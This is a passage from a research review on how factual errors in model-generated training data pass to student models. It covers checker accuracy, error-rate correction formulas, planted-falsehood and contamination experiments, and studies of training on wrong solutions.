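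The new labels alone raised Gemini's measured accuracy on QAGS-C from 87.7 to 96.2 percent. The higher figure is probably somewhat too high, because the reviewers were two of the paper's authors and saw the models' explanations before deciding. They also looked only at disagreements, so a label stayed wrong if both models had made the same mistake. Gharsallah and colleagues report that *TRUE* also found annotation errors, in 35 of the 80 examples that its three best checkers had all misclassified.

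### Supported but beside the point

A claim can be true and supported by evidence without answering the question. Amatya and colleagues found many such claims in models' answers when they retested five methods for training models to be more factual. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil type. VeriScore, the claim-counting method of Song and colleagues, counted nearly all of these claims as supported. A filter that keeps answers with high factual precision would therefore keep this one, although it contains nothing about Suarez.

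The researchers then had a language model label each claim as relevant or not, and credited only claims that were both supported and relevant. Among models that wrote answers of normal length, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on a second set of factual prompts. These drops are upper limits, because the labeling model marked many relevant claims as irrelevant. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its labels, and among the claims they agreed on, only 55 percent of those labeled irrelevant really were.

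SAFE, the earlier method that split Longwood House into four overlapping claims, checked claims for relevance, but Song and colleagues objected that this check also removed claims worth verifying. Repetition also inflates the score. One biography yielded "was a community leader" twice, with a change of article, and VeriScore credited both. When the researchers ran the extraction twice on the same answers, fewer than half produced identical lists of claims.

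### Checkers that learned from generated labels

Many checkers are trained on labels that another model wrote, so they have the same weakness as the models whose training data they screen. *TrueTeacher* used a large language model to label examples for factual consistency, then trained smaller checkers on those labels. If the large model regularly misses a certain kind of error, the smaller ones can learn to miss it too. The problem is worse if the large model also wrote the answers being checked, because the checker may have learned to accept the same false claims that the model makes.

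One remedy is to create examples by editing text, so that the edit determines the label. MiniCheck removes a needed sentence from a document, and Gharsallah and colleagues replace a date. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) had a model spoil a passage on purpose and trained a judge of text quality to prefer the original. But an edit meant to introduce an error may leave the meaning unchanged, which makes the label wrong, or it may spoil the passage so obviously that the judge learns little from it.

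Tan and colleagues had no such construction for safety, so they asked a model for its verdict on each example eight times and kept only the examples on which all eight verdicts agreed. This filter lets through any mistake that the model makes every time, and it tends to leave out the borderline cases that a judge most needs to practise on. They trained a single judge on both the quality and the safety examples. A developer could prepare examples for factual accuracy in the same two ways.

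People can also check or write the examples. Gharsallah and colleagues mention BUMP, a test set of 889 pairs of summaries. Human writers produced all of its errors, because its creators had found that models make different errors from people. Gharsallah and colleagues instead compared their generated errors with an expert's on 20 questions. Two evaluators who did not know which errors were generated mostly had no clear preference. They agreed with each other little more than chance would predict, so the comparison can't rule out small differences.

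### Correcting a measured error rate

A developer who knows how often a checker errs can use simple arithmetic to correct the error rate it reports, but measuring the checker's errors takes human labels. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, two authors labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. On the claims where they agreed, they confirmed 97 percent of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65 percent of its rejections. VeriScore was therefore more likely to understate an answer's accuracy than to overstate it.

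Those percentages do not carry over to a dataset with more or fewer errors in it. Two other quantities describe the checker in a way that depends less on the data:

- Sensitivity ($Se$) is the share of wrong claims that the checker flags.
- Specificity ($Sp$) is the share of right claims that it passes.

Suppose $Se = 0.8$ and $Sp = 0.9$, and 200 of a teacher's 1,000 claims are wrong. The checker flags 160 of the wrong claims and 80 of the 800 right ones, 240 in all, so two thirds of its flags are correct. If only 50 claims were wrong, the same checker would flag 40 wrong claims and 95 right ones, so fewer than a third of its flags would be correct.

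The developer sees the 240 flags and wants to know the number of wrong claims. Let $q$ be the measured error rate, meaning the share of claims that the checker flags, and $e$ the true one. The flagged claims consist of the wrong claims that the checker caught and the right claims that it flagged by mistake:

$$q = Se \cdot e + (1 - Sp)(1 - e)$$

Collecting the terms in $e$ gives $q = (Se + Sp - 1)\,e + (1 - Sp)$, and therefore

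$$e = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

With $q = 0.24$, this is $(0.24 + 0.9 - 1)/(0.8 + 0.9 - 1) = 0.14/0.70 = 0.20$, which matches the 200 wrong claims. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for model judges and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is using an imperfect test.

The correction can raise or lower the measured error rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true error rate at which the correction changes direction. (The paper defines sensitivity on correct answers, the reverse of the definition here, but the formula has the same form.) In the notation above, the measured rate is too high when the true rate is below $(1-Sp)/(2-Se-Sp)$ and too low when it is above. For this checker, the turning point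 is one third. A dataset with 20 percent errors appears to have 24 percent, and one with 60 percent appears to have 52 percent, so the checker understates the difference between a good teacher and a bad one.

The corrected figure is also less certain than it looks, because $Se$ and $Sp$ are themselves estimates. Suppose they were measured on 100 wrong claims and 100 right ones, all labelled by people. By the variance formula that Lee and colleagues give, the 95 percent interval around 0.20 would run from about 0.13 to 0.27, even if the checker had scored a practically unlimited number of claims. The uncorrected 0.24 lies inside that interval. Narrowing the interval to 0.02 either side would take about 2,500 labels, again split evenly. Most of the uncertainty here comes from the specificity, because most of the claims are right, so the developer would do better to label more right claims than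 wrong ones.

The formula can also give impossible answers. A specificity of 0.9 implies that the checker above flags about 10 percent of claims even when none are wrong, so if it flagged only 6 percent, the estimate would be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a classifier that compared comments from different reviewers. The classifier had a specificity of 91 out of 94, or 0.968, so the researchers set the estimate to zero whenever the measured rate fell below 3.2 percent.

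Low sensitivity, by contrast, makes the reported error rate too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that detected only about a fifth of the fault patterns in an AI agent's conversations, and warns that a near-zero rate from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate. Even with no false alarms, a checker with a sensitivity of 0.2 would report an error rate of 2 percent if 10 percent of the claims were wrong. The same paper points out that sensitivity must be measured on the same unit as the error rate. A figure for single claims cannot correct a rate for whole answers. If a checker had a specificity of 0.9 per claim and its mistakes were independent, it would pass an answer with five correct claims without a flag only 59 percent of the time.

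The assumption most likely to fail is that a checker is equally accurate on every model's answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested it on two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. On biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, $Se + Sp - 1$ was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. The correction formula divides by this number, so at 0.09 an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes about eleven points in the corrected rate. When Fiedler used one model's calibration for both, a comparison confidently favored the wrong model. A developer who wants to choose between two teachers by their corrected error rates therefore needs human labels on each teacher's answers.

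## The view that students repeat their teachers' errors

The training loss does not measure whether an answer is true, so the obvious prediction is that a student learns its teacher's false answers along with the true ones. How much this matters depends first on how many of the teacher's answers are false.

### How often generated text is wrong

*Continually self-improving AI* compares generated documents with real ones, using an automated check for factual errors on 10,000 documents from each source. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) introduced the generation method, which trains a model on pairs of related documents to write the second from the first. The trained model then writes new documents, using real ones as seeds.

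| Source of the documents | Share with a factual error |
|---|---|
| Real web pages | 1.8% |
| 3-billion-parameter model, 10 billion tokens of real text | 15.1% |
| 3-billion-parameter model, 50 billion tokens of real text | 8.7% |
| 6-billion-parameter model, 50 billion tokens of real text | 6.5% |

The method doesn't require the new document to be true. One seed was a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego. The model used it to write an article stating that the city had just under 100 coffee shops, almost half of them on one avenue. The post, as quoted, gives neither figure.

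The checker also makes mistakes, but its results on real pages limit how much they can matter. Even if every error it reported in a real page was a false alarm, at least 13.5 percent of the documents in the worst group would still contain an error, by the correction formula for imperfect checkers. This assumes that the checker raises false alarms no more often on generated text than on real pages.

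These rates give the share of documents that contain at least one false claim. If each document contains 20 checkable claims and errors are independent, a rate of 15.1 percent means fewer than one claim in a hundred is false. That is far better than the factual precision of most model-written biographies, which is measured per claim, so the two kinds of figure aren't directly comparable.

The generated text was also useful despite its errors. A model trained on real documents plus the worst group of generated text averaged 50.0 percent on six question-answering benchmarks, compared with 47.7 percent for a model trained repeatedly on the real documents alone. This doesn't show that the errors were harmless, because no model was trained on a corrected version of the same generated text.

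### A study adviser trained on unchecked answers

Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, looked for the same errors in the answers of a teacher and its student. The paper first appeared in April 2025. The current version is substantially rewritten. It retracts or corrects two claims about the training run and adds this audit.

The teacher, an early Google model called Gemini 1.0 Pro, wrote 2,676 conversations between an adviser and people hoping to study abroad. Of these, 2,274 were used for training and the rest for testing. The questions came from templates filled with random countries, degrees and universities, so some were about courses that don't exist, such as a master's in data science at Harvard Medical School, and Gemini answered those too. Every conversation passed a scripted format check, and scripts also checked for duplicates and length, but no step checked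 the facts.

The student was Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. Hosen put 50 test questions to the original model and the trained one, and a Claude model rated the answers blind. It preferred the original model on 23 questions (46 percent) and the trained one on 9 (18 percent), with 18 ties. The mean accuracy rating fell from 2.14 to 1.74 out of 3. The original model declined or hedged on only two questions and the trained model on one, so avoiding questions doesn't explain the original model's lead.

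The accuracy ratings differed on 18 questions, and the original model was rated higher on 16 of them. Hosen checked the most sensitive of these cases against official sources. The trained model had made a confident factual error in four of them, and the original model had made none. The training answers contained similar errors.

| Topic | Trained student's error | Related error in the training answers |
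|---|---|---|
| Health cover in Australia | International students can join Medicare, the public scheme, after six months | They may be eligible after twelve months |
| Medical degrees | Explains how to enter a Bachelor of Medicine at Stanford, which has no such program | Gives entry requirements for a "Bachelor of Medicine" at Oxford, whose degree has another name |
| Scholarships for Brazilians in Bangladesh | Names scholarships that do not appear to exist | Offers Commonwealth Scholarships, although Brazil is not in the Commonwealth |
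| Harvard Medical School | All applicants must submit scores from the GRE, a general graduate admissions test | Invents requirements for the nonexistent data science degree |

Hosen concludes that the student inherited all four errors. They are the same type of error as the teacher's, but only the Medicare answer repeats the same false claim, and even that answer gives a different waiting period. In the other three cases, the student seems to have learned a habit of supplying plausible details for whatever the question mentions. A filter that deleted particular false sentences might leave enough other examples to teach the same habit.

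Factual errors were common in the training data. In a random sample of 40 training answers, the Claude judge found a clear error in 11 (27.5 percent), or 16 (40 percent) counting less certain cases. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at 16 to 43 percent and 26 to 55 percent.

Training raised the model's BERTScore, a common measure of how closely an answer's meaning matches that of a reference answer, from 0.098 to 0.161. Two measures of shared wording also rose, so a developer who looked only at these scores would have released the trained model, even though it was worse. The reference answers came from the same Gemini model as the training data. A student that learns to write like Gemini will therefore score higher, including when it copies Gemini's mistakes, and a correct answer about Medicare will score lower if the reference is wrong.

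The evidence is still thin. There was one training run, and the same judge rated the answers, determined which questions were candidates for the audit and estimated the error rate of the training data. No student trained on corrected versions of the same answers. The training data probably also contained many details that Mistral didn't know, which may have caused errors even when they were true. It would help to compare the student's errors on questions whose closest training answers are right with its errors where those answers are wrong, as Hosen proposes, but nobody has done this for this model.

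### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers who plant the errors themselves know where a student's mistake came from. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, did this to test methods that trace a model's output back to its training examples. They chose 20 answers, such as Microsoft, Rome and piano, and collected short factual prompts for each. They set aside a tenth of the prompts for testing. In half of the rest, they replaced the right answer with a fixed wrong one. For example, a prompt about the origin of caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, got the answer "Canada". They then added 3,000 unrelated facts.

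| Model | Planted falsehood, before and after training | Correct answer, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2.3% → 9.1% | 24.2% → 29.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.8% → 13.6% | 51.2% → 57.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% → 43.6% | 85.5% → 37.2% |

The two smaller models learned from both the true and false halves of the data, so they gave more correct answers and more false ones. The largest model already knew most of the facts, so it learned little from the true half. After training, it gave true and false answers about equally often, as in the training data.

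The test prompts weren't in the training data. For a prompt about where Pietro Ferrero died, the answer after training was Canada instead of Italy. The students had learned to swap one answer for another, and they applied the swap to facts that nobody had falsified.

Jiao and colleagues then used several methods to rank the training examples by their influence on the false answers, removed the top ten for each of the 20 answers, and retrained. They tested the new models on prompts that had produced the planted falsehood in all five earlier runs. The 8-billion-parameter model now repeated the falsehood 1.0 percent of the time with the best method and 32.5 percent with the worst. Each answer had about sixty false examples on average, so most of them remained in the data. The researchers report no run with ten random examples removed, so part of the fall may come from retraining alone. But retraining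 wouldn't explain the gap between the methods, which suggests that a few examples caused many of the false answers.

Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, tested a broader kind of error. For 11,265 prompts with good answers, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash write new answers that kept the requested format but contradicted the content. These made up 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the training data. Of the study's 23 models, the 12 that could already follow instructions were trained on these mixtures.

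The 12 models averaged 81 percent accuracy on 2,018 test questions before this training, and about 25 percent at high levels of contamination. Their grammar stayed nearly perfect, and their answers stayed close to the correct ones in topic and vocabulary, so the damage would be hard to notice without checking the facts.

The same study also trained models on answers that belonged to other questions. When these made up a quarter of the data, accuracy stayed near 80 percent, and the models gave irrelevant answers consistently only when all of the training answers were irrelevant. They learned the contradictory pattern at a much lower share, in many cases 25 percent. Models therefore seem to learn more from a false answer that fits the question than from an irrelevant one. This is a problem for teacher-written data, because a teacher's mistakes nearly always fit the question.

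Larger models learned to contradict more readily, which Scaria and colleagues call a "capability curse". The most accurate model, Phi-4 Mini, also lost the most accuracy. Some of that loss is due to its high starting score, since a model that starts at 97 percent can lose more than one that starts at 42. But the share of answers that followed the false pattern also rose with model size, which a high starting score doesn't explain.

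Both experiments used far more error than a careful developer would accept, and the errors were systematic. The results show that students can learn false answers, even about facts they already knew, but they don't show what happens when 2 percent of a teacher's answers are wrong in unrelated ways.

### Confidence can pass to the student too

A student can learn from its teacher's probabilities as well as its answers. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured how well those probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. A student wrote 16 answers to each question, and the researchers checked whether the distillation loss favored a wrong answer over a correct one. With Gemma 3 12B as the teacher, the loss favored a wrong answer on 23 percent of questions in a math set and 39 percent in a common-sense set. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions,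 the larger of two teachers did no better. The figure was 60 percent with Qwen3 8B and 66 percent with Qwen3 32B.

The researchers then altered some teachers so that distillation from them would fail, which a company might do to stop competitors from copying its model. The altered Gemma teacher still got 79 percent of the common-sense questions right, but its student's score fell from 69 to 28 percent.

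Some of the failed students gave fluent, confident and false answers, mostly to questions that depend on remembered facts. Zhan and colleagues hypothesize that the teachers had learned to guess during earlier training, which rewarded correct final answers, and that distillation passed this overconfidence on. They examined only students of teachers they had deliberately altered. A check of the teachers' final answers would have found little wrong. If overconfidence does spread this way, a student can become overconfident without copying any false claims from its teacher.

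### Errors along a chain of answers

Many pipelines produce an answer in steps, with each step depending on the ones before it. If there are five steps, and each is right 95 percent of the time when the earlier ones are right, the whole chain is right with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$. About 23 percent of chains therefore contain an error. With ten steps, about 40 percent do.

If every step becomes a training target, it also matters whether errors spread. When each mistake stays where it is, 5 percent of the steps are false. When the first mistake makes every later step false, the expected number of false steps per chain is

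$$\sum_{k=1}^{5}\left(1-0.95^k\right) \approx 0.70$$

or 14 percent of the steps. The number of faulty chains is the same in both cases, but the second produces nearly three times as many false targets.

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested two ways an error could spread. In the first test, a model read a text with one false statement in it, for example that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and then answered a question about that fact. Most current language models use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different parts of a text. Every such model tested with at least 410 million parameters repeated the falsehood more than 90 percent of the time in the longer texts, even for facts it had answered correctly without the text. The models were partly following instructions, because the prompt included examples with instructions to answer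 only from the text. But a pipeline step that receives an earlier answer often has similar instructions.

The second test measured how a false fact affects the claims that follow it. The researchers asked three larger, instruction-trained models 200 obscure questions and found 111 answers in which a wrong fact led to further claims. They cut each answer off at the wrong fact, inserted the correct one, and let the model continue. In the Opera House example, this would mean changing 1975 to 1973 and having the model write the rest again. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 percent.

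When the researchers replaced the first error with a different wrong fact (say, 1978 instead of 1975), later errors fell about as much as when they inserted the correct fact. The improvement after a correction is therefore not strong evidence that the first error causes the later ones. Among the 97 answers that the model continued in both cases, 45 percent had a later error after the correct fact and 39 percent after the new wrong one, a difference well within chance. The new continuations were about as long as the old ones, so shorter answers don't explain the drop in errors.

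Whether the inserted fact was true made no detectable difference, so these results don't support the idea that a false fact misleads the model and a true one would correct it. Sadi and colleagues suggest that any change may interrupt a series of inventions that the original error had started, or that the later errors were separate inventions that happened to be less common after a fresh start. The selection of answers may also have contributed. The researchers had picked answers in which the model built on its mistake, so almost any new attempt might look better, and they had no condition in which the model tried again after its original error.

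The models also got only 2 of the 111 questions right when the researchers asked each one again on its own. A model with so little information about a subject may well make errors whatever the first fact is, and the result could be different for subjects on which it can answer accurately. If a developer repairing training answers had corrected the first false date and regenerated the rest, nearly half of the answers would still have contained an error.

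## The view that moderate error rates do little harm, and the errors for which it holds

A teacher model's ordinary mistakes are usually rarer and less uniform than errors that researchers plant. Some researchers argue that a student model can still learn a great deal from answers containing ordinary mistakes, because much of what it learns is how to approach a task. Most of their evidence comes from mathematics, where the tests use new problems and so measure reasoning more than recall.

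### Training on wrong solutions

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model attempt each problem in several training sets 64 times, writing out its steps. They trained some smaller models on one solution per problem with the right final answer, others on one per problem with a wrong final answer, and others on solutions written by people. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a two-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 29 percent after training on the human solutions, 38 percent after training on generated solutions with right answers, and 40 percent after training on generated solutions with wrong answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the three scores were 17, 23 and 19 percent.

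A solution with a wrong final answer may be right in nearly every step. To test how much error a student can tolerate, the researchers also had the large model write solutions that were wrong throughout, with made-up formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with solutions that ended in the right answer, in various proportions. The table gives the small Gemma model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems, using the best score from each training run.

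| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training, no examples in the prompt | 12% |
| No training, four worked examples in the prompt | 17% |
| Human-written solutions | 17% |
| Generated solutions with right answers | 23% |
| Generated, 25% of them thoroughly flawed | 18% |
| Generated, 50% flawed | 14% |
| Generated, 75% flawed | 12% |
| Generated, all flawed | 8% |

Chandra and colleagues conclude that models tolerate moderate error rates. A student model trained on solutions of which a quarter were flawed did as well as one trained on human-written solutions, and when all the solutions were flawed, it scored only nine percentage points lower than the model trained on human-written ones.

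Human-written solutions are a weak baseline here, though, because the untrained model did just as well when its prompt included four worked examples. When a quarter of the generated solutions were flawed, accuracy was five points lower than with generated solutions that had right answers. It was fifteen points lower when all were flawed, which left the student worse than with no training. Five points is nearly half of what training had added to the untrained model's 12 percent, and most of what it had added to the 17 percent the model scored with worked examples.

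The researchers give two reasons why wrong solutions can still help. One is that the student model already assigns generated text a fairly high probability. Training then has less to change in the student's wording, and the student can learn the form of the reasoning, such as how to split a problem into parts and carry a result forward. At the start of training, the student's loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and between 0.55 and 0.59 on all the generated ones.

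To test this explanation, the researchers had the large Gemma model rephrase the human solutions without changing their content. The small student's accuracy rose from 17 to 20 percent. A nine-billion-parameter student's accuracy rose from 30 to 37 percent, three points higher than when it was trained on generated solutions with correct answers. But the rephrased text was only slightly more predictable to the student than the original, so something else about the new wording may have helped too.

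Closeness also can't explain the differences among the generated solutions in the table, where correctness mattered a good deal even though the wording was about equally familiar. The starting loss was 0.59 for the entirely flawed set and 0.57 for the set with right answers, but students trained on the flawed set scored 8 percent and those trained on the other scored 23 percent.

The other reason is that many "wrong" solutions are mostly right. Chandra and colleagues read ten of the large Gemma model's solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. Of ten with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed. One of these, for a problem about the number of ways to choose four courses from six under certain conditions, counted the same three combinations three times and arrived at nine, which happens to be correct. Sorting by final answer therefore separates good reasoning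 from bad only roughly, and the "right" and "wrong" solutions being compared differ less in quality than one might expect.

Tolerance also depends on the task. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four given numbers to reach a target, every step has to be exact. The small Gemma student solved 36 percent of the puzzles after training on correct solutions and 16 percent after training on incorrect ones, and two other students showed similar gaps. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer, which found that models tolerated many isolated errors in their training data but were sensitive to even a few errors that made every later step wrong.

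In a larger experiment, reported in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that training on wrong solutions did almost no harm. They had a Qwen model solve 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 right solutions and 25,778 wrong ones. Student models trained only on the wrong solutions reached, on average, 97.7 percent of the accuracy of those trained on the right ones. On tests of general knowledge, science and coding, the gap averaged about one percentage point.

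The researchers then tested students on the training problems. A four-billion-parameter student solved 13.1 percent of them before training, 36.4 percent after training on right solutions, and 34.6 percent after training on wrong ones. If it had mainly memorized the wrong answers, its score should have fallen. Yu and colleagues infer that the student learns to organize its existing knowledge into long, step-by-step work.

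The wrong solutions came disproportionately from hard problems, which a model fails more often, so the two training sets differed in difficulty as well as correctness. Practice on harder problems may have offset some of the harm from the errors. The same researchers found that adding five wrong solutions for each of 512 right ones raised a student model's average score from 20.4 to 26.4 percent. That student was also trained on six times as many examples, so the result shows that wrong solutions are better than none when right ones are scarce.

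*Stepwise-Querying* (2026) reports that students trained on all of a teacher's solutions did better than students trained only on solutions with correct final answers. It also cites earlier work in which deleting or shuffling the steps of a solution hurt students more than wrong answers did. This fits the idea that students learn the form of the reasoning.

The argument is much weaker for facts that a student has to remember. Reasoning can't produce the year the Sydney Opera House opened, for example. If the teacher wrongly answers "1975", there are no correct steps around the error for the student to learn from. The study adviser that Hosen trained on unchecked factual answers became less accurate.

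### Replacing human-written data

A model that answers from a document needs to recall less from its training. In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to answer questions about a Samsung television, using passages from the manual. One training set had 534 crowdsourced questions, and the others each had 416 questions and answers that a model generated from the same parts of the manual. Three linguistics students judged 100 answers from each trained model and marked an answer as hallucinated if it contained information that wasn't in the manual.

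The models trained on generated data hallucinated in 7 answers when Llama had written the data and in 9 when GPT-4o had. The models trained on the crowdsourced questions hallucinated in 13 or 14, depending on how the researchers had cleaned the answers.

This is weak evidence that errors are harmless. In the crowdsourced set, people wrote the questions but Llama wrote the answers. GPT-4o also cleaned all the generated data before training. The differences are also small, and chance could easily produce a gap between 7 and 13 in a hundred answers.

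The researchers also tested the effect of errors more directly. They trained one student on Llama's uncorrected answers to the crowdsourced questions, and another on the same answers after one of the authors had corrected them by hand. On 50 test questions, the first student had a factual precision of 0.880 and the second 0.881. The hand corrections seem to have made almost no difference, although 50 questions would reveal only a large one. A third student, trained on answers corrected by GPT-4o, scored 0.897, and a fourth, trained on answers corrected by a larger Llama model, scored 0.820. All four scored below the original model, which scored 0.908.

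Lewis and colleagues suspect that familiarity matters more. They had one question-answer pair from GPT-4o and one from Llama for each passage, and measured how predictable each pair was to the student. They then built two training sets, each half from GPT-4o and half from Llama, one with the pairs that were relatively familiar to the student and the other with the rest. The student's factual precision was 0.910 after training on the more familiar set and 0.883 after training on the less familiar one, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

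An older study, *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024), found that generated examples can replace most human-written ones. It used four datasets for fact verification (deciding whether a text supports a claim) and four for question answering. The number of training examples stayed fixed while examples that GPT-3.5 had generated from source texts gradually replaced the human-written ones. Performance fell only slightly when up to 90 percent were replaced, but considerably more when the last 10 percent were. With 5,000 training examples, including as few as 125 human-written ones reliably improved the trained model.

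Ashok and May did not report how many of the generated examples were wrong, so the study shows how far generated data can replace human data, but not how much error a student tolerates. The test questions came from the same human-written datasets as the human examples, so a few of those examples may have helped by showing the student what the test looks like, regardless of the quality of the generated examples.

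### When wrong answers cancel out

A single error rate can describe very different data. Suppose a training set contains the same question many times, and 40 percent of the answers are right. The other 60 percent are spread over ten wrong answers, each with 6 percent. If the share of answer $i$ is $f_i$ and the student gives it probability $p_i$, the average loss is

$$-\sum_i f_i \ln p_i$$

This loss is lowest when $p_i = f_i$ for every answer, so an ideally trained student gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the data, which is 0.40 for the right answer and 0.06 for each wrong one. If the student always returns its most probable answer, it is right every time, although most of its training answers were wrong.

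Now suppose the 60 percent of answers that are wrong all contain the same falsehood. The student gives that falsehood a probability of 0.60 and returns it every time. The error rate is the same in both cases, but the student's accuracy on this question falls from 100 percent to zero.

More generally, if a share $r$ of the answers is right and the rest is spread evenly over $N$ alternatives, the right answer remains the most probable as long as

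$$r > \frac{1-r}{N}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad r > \frac{1}{N+1}$$

With ten alternatives, the right answer needs just over 9 percent of the data. With one alternative it needs a majority.

This protection holds only if the student returns its most probable answer and the data contain several answers that bear on the same point. A student that instead draws answers at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots often do, is wrong 60 percent of the time in both cases. If the travel company asks its teacher about the Opera House only once and gets 1975, the data contain no other answers to outnumber that error. The student may still give the right year if it learned it earlier, but otherwise it has only the error to learn from.

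In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) compared the effects of scattered and systematic errors, using data written by a language model. Their student model, Laya, reads a message and picks one of several listed options, such as the department that should handle a complaint. After training on 2,818 examples, it got 86.9 percent of 1,065 test items right. The researchers then replaced some of the training labels, either with a random wrong option or consistently with the wrong option that well-trained versions of Laya ranked as most plausible.

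| Labels replaced | Replacement | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Random wrong option | −0.2 |
| 20% | Random wrong option | −3.4 |
| 40% | Random wrong option | −8.7 |
| 20% | Same plausible wrong option | −7.4 |

At a 20 percent error rate, systematic errors, which agreed with one another, did more than twice as much damage as random ones. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the uncertainty around the first figure is wide enough to include a loss of 1.7 points. The systematic errors were also more plausible than the random ones, and no run tests agreement and plausibility separately. Khan and Misri also trained a simple classifier based on word counts on the same labels. It lost 19.5 points with 40 percent random errors and 35.1 points with 40 percent systematic errors.

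Laya's confidence changed more than its accuracy. With clean data, its average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. With 40 percent random errors, its average confidence was about 54 percent, 24.3 points below its accuracy. That is roughly what the calculation above predicts for a student that reproduces the shares of labels in its data. Khan and Misri set the confidence levels using examples with the same share of wrong labels, which may explain part of the shift. An accuracy score would not show this change, and it may not show changes in behavior either.

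To estimate how systematic teachers' errors are, Khan and Misri had a model from another family label the test items. Its labels differed from the originals on 3.5 percent of them. Where the two models chose different options from a list, the second model chose the "plausible wrong option" in 16 of 33 cases, though many questions had only three options, so chance would account for a good part of that. If the same share of the training labels is wrong, Khan and Misri estimate that Laya loses about 0.1 points if the errors are random and 1.3 if they are all systematic. Either loss is small, which supports the view that moderate error rates do little harm on this kind of task.

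However, the researchers had already filtered those labels, keeping an example only if a second pass that did not see the intended answer arrived at the same one. This kind of check, like keeping only a teacher's stable answers, reduces the number of errors, but a larger proportion of those that remain are systematic.

Errors can also match the student's weaknesses. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on models that improve themselves with examples they generate, distinguishes two training sets with equal error rates. If the errors are unrelated to the input, the best solution for the student stays the same even at substantial error rates, a result the paper credits to a 2013 study. If the errors fall on questions the student already gets wrong, further training reinforces them. This is likely when a model learns from its own answers, because the teacher and the student then have the same gaps.

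Random errors can do harm in practice. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained three models on questions about short passages and replaced some of the training answers with answers to other questions. The scores below measure how many words a trained model's answer shares with the correct one.

| Student | No errors | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
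| Qwen2 0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |

The replaced answers were scattered, so by the calculation above a student that returned its most probable answer should have lost almost nothing. But two of the three models lost about seven points when 20 percent of answers were replaced. Llama 2 did much worse at 30 percent than at 40, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs. Scaria and colleagues found that irrelevant answers did little harm when they made up a quarter of the data. The two studies therefore conflict, and how much harm random errors do probably depends on the model and the training method.

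The same three students also learned to classify reviews as positive or negative. With only two possible labels, all errors on a given review produce the same wrong label. When 40 percent of the labels were wrong, the right label still had a clear majority, but accuracy fell by 9 points for Llama 2, 16 for GPT-2 and 37 for Qwen2. An ideally trained student would have lost no accuracy, but real students train on a limited number of examples, and a 60 to 40 majority can disappear by chance among the few that resemble a given review.

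### A right answer can rank first and still be improbable

Some studies measure whether a model prefers the truth by comparing the probability of a right answer with that of one wrong answer. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) shows that scattered errors inflate this measure. In the example above, the right answer has a probability of 0.40 and each wrong answer has 0.06, so the right answer wins every comparison even though the wrong answers have a combined probability of 0.60.

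Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, half of them with right solutions and half with wrong ones. The wrong solutions followed one or more false rules. With several rules, chance decided which one applied to each problem. Alongside the usual paired comparison, Krestnikov calculated the right answer's share of the total probability:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

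The sum covers all the false answers that the rules could produce. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its data has a share of 50 percent, however many rules there are.

| Number of false rules | Pairs in which the right answer wins | Right answer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

As the number of false rules grew, the model ranked the right answer above a false one in far more pairs, but the total probability of false answers did not fall. With ten rules, it ranked the right answer higher in nine pairs out of ten but still gave the false answers 61 percent of the probability. The decline in the last column is partly due to the measure, which picks up more stray probability as the list of false answers grows. The first version of the paper treated the rise in paired accuracy as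 evidence that models favor truth because it is easier to compress, but the revised version withdraws that claim.

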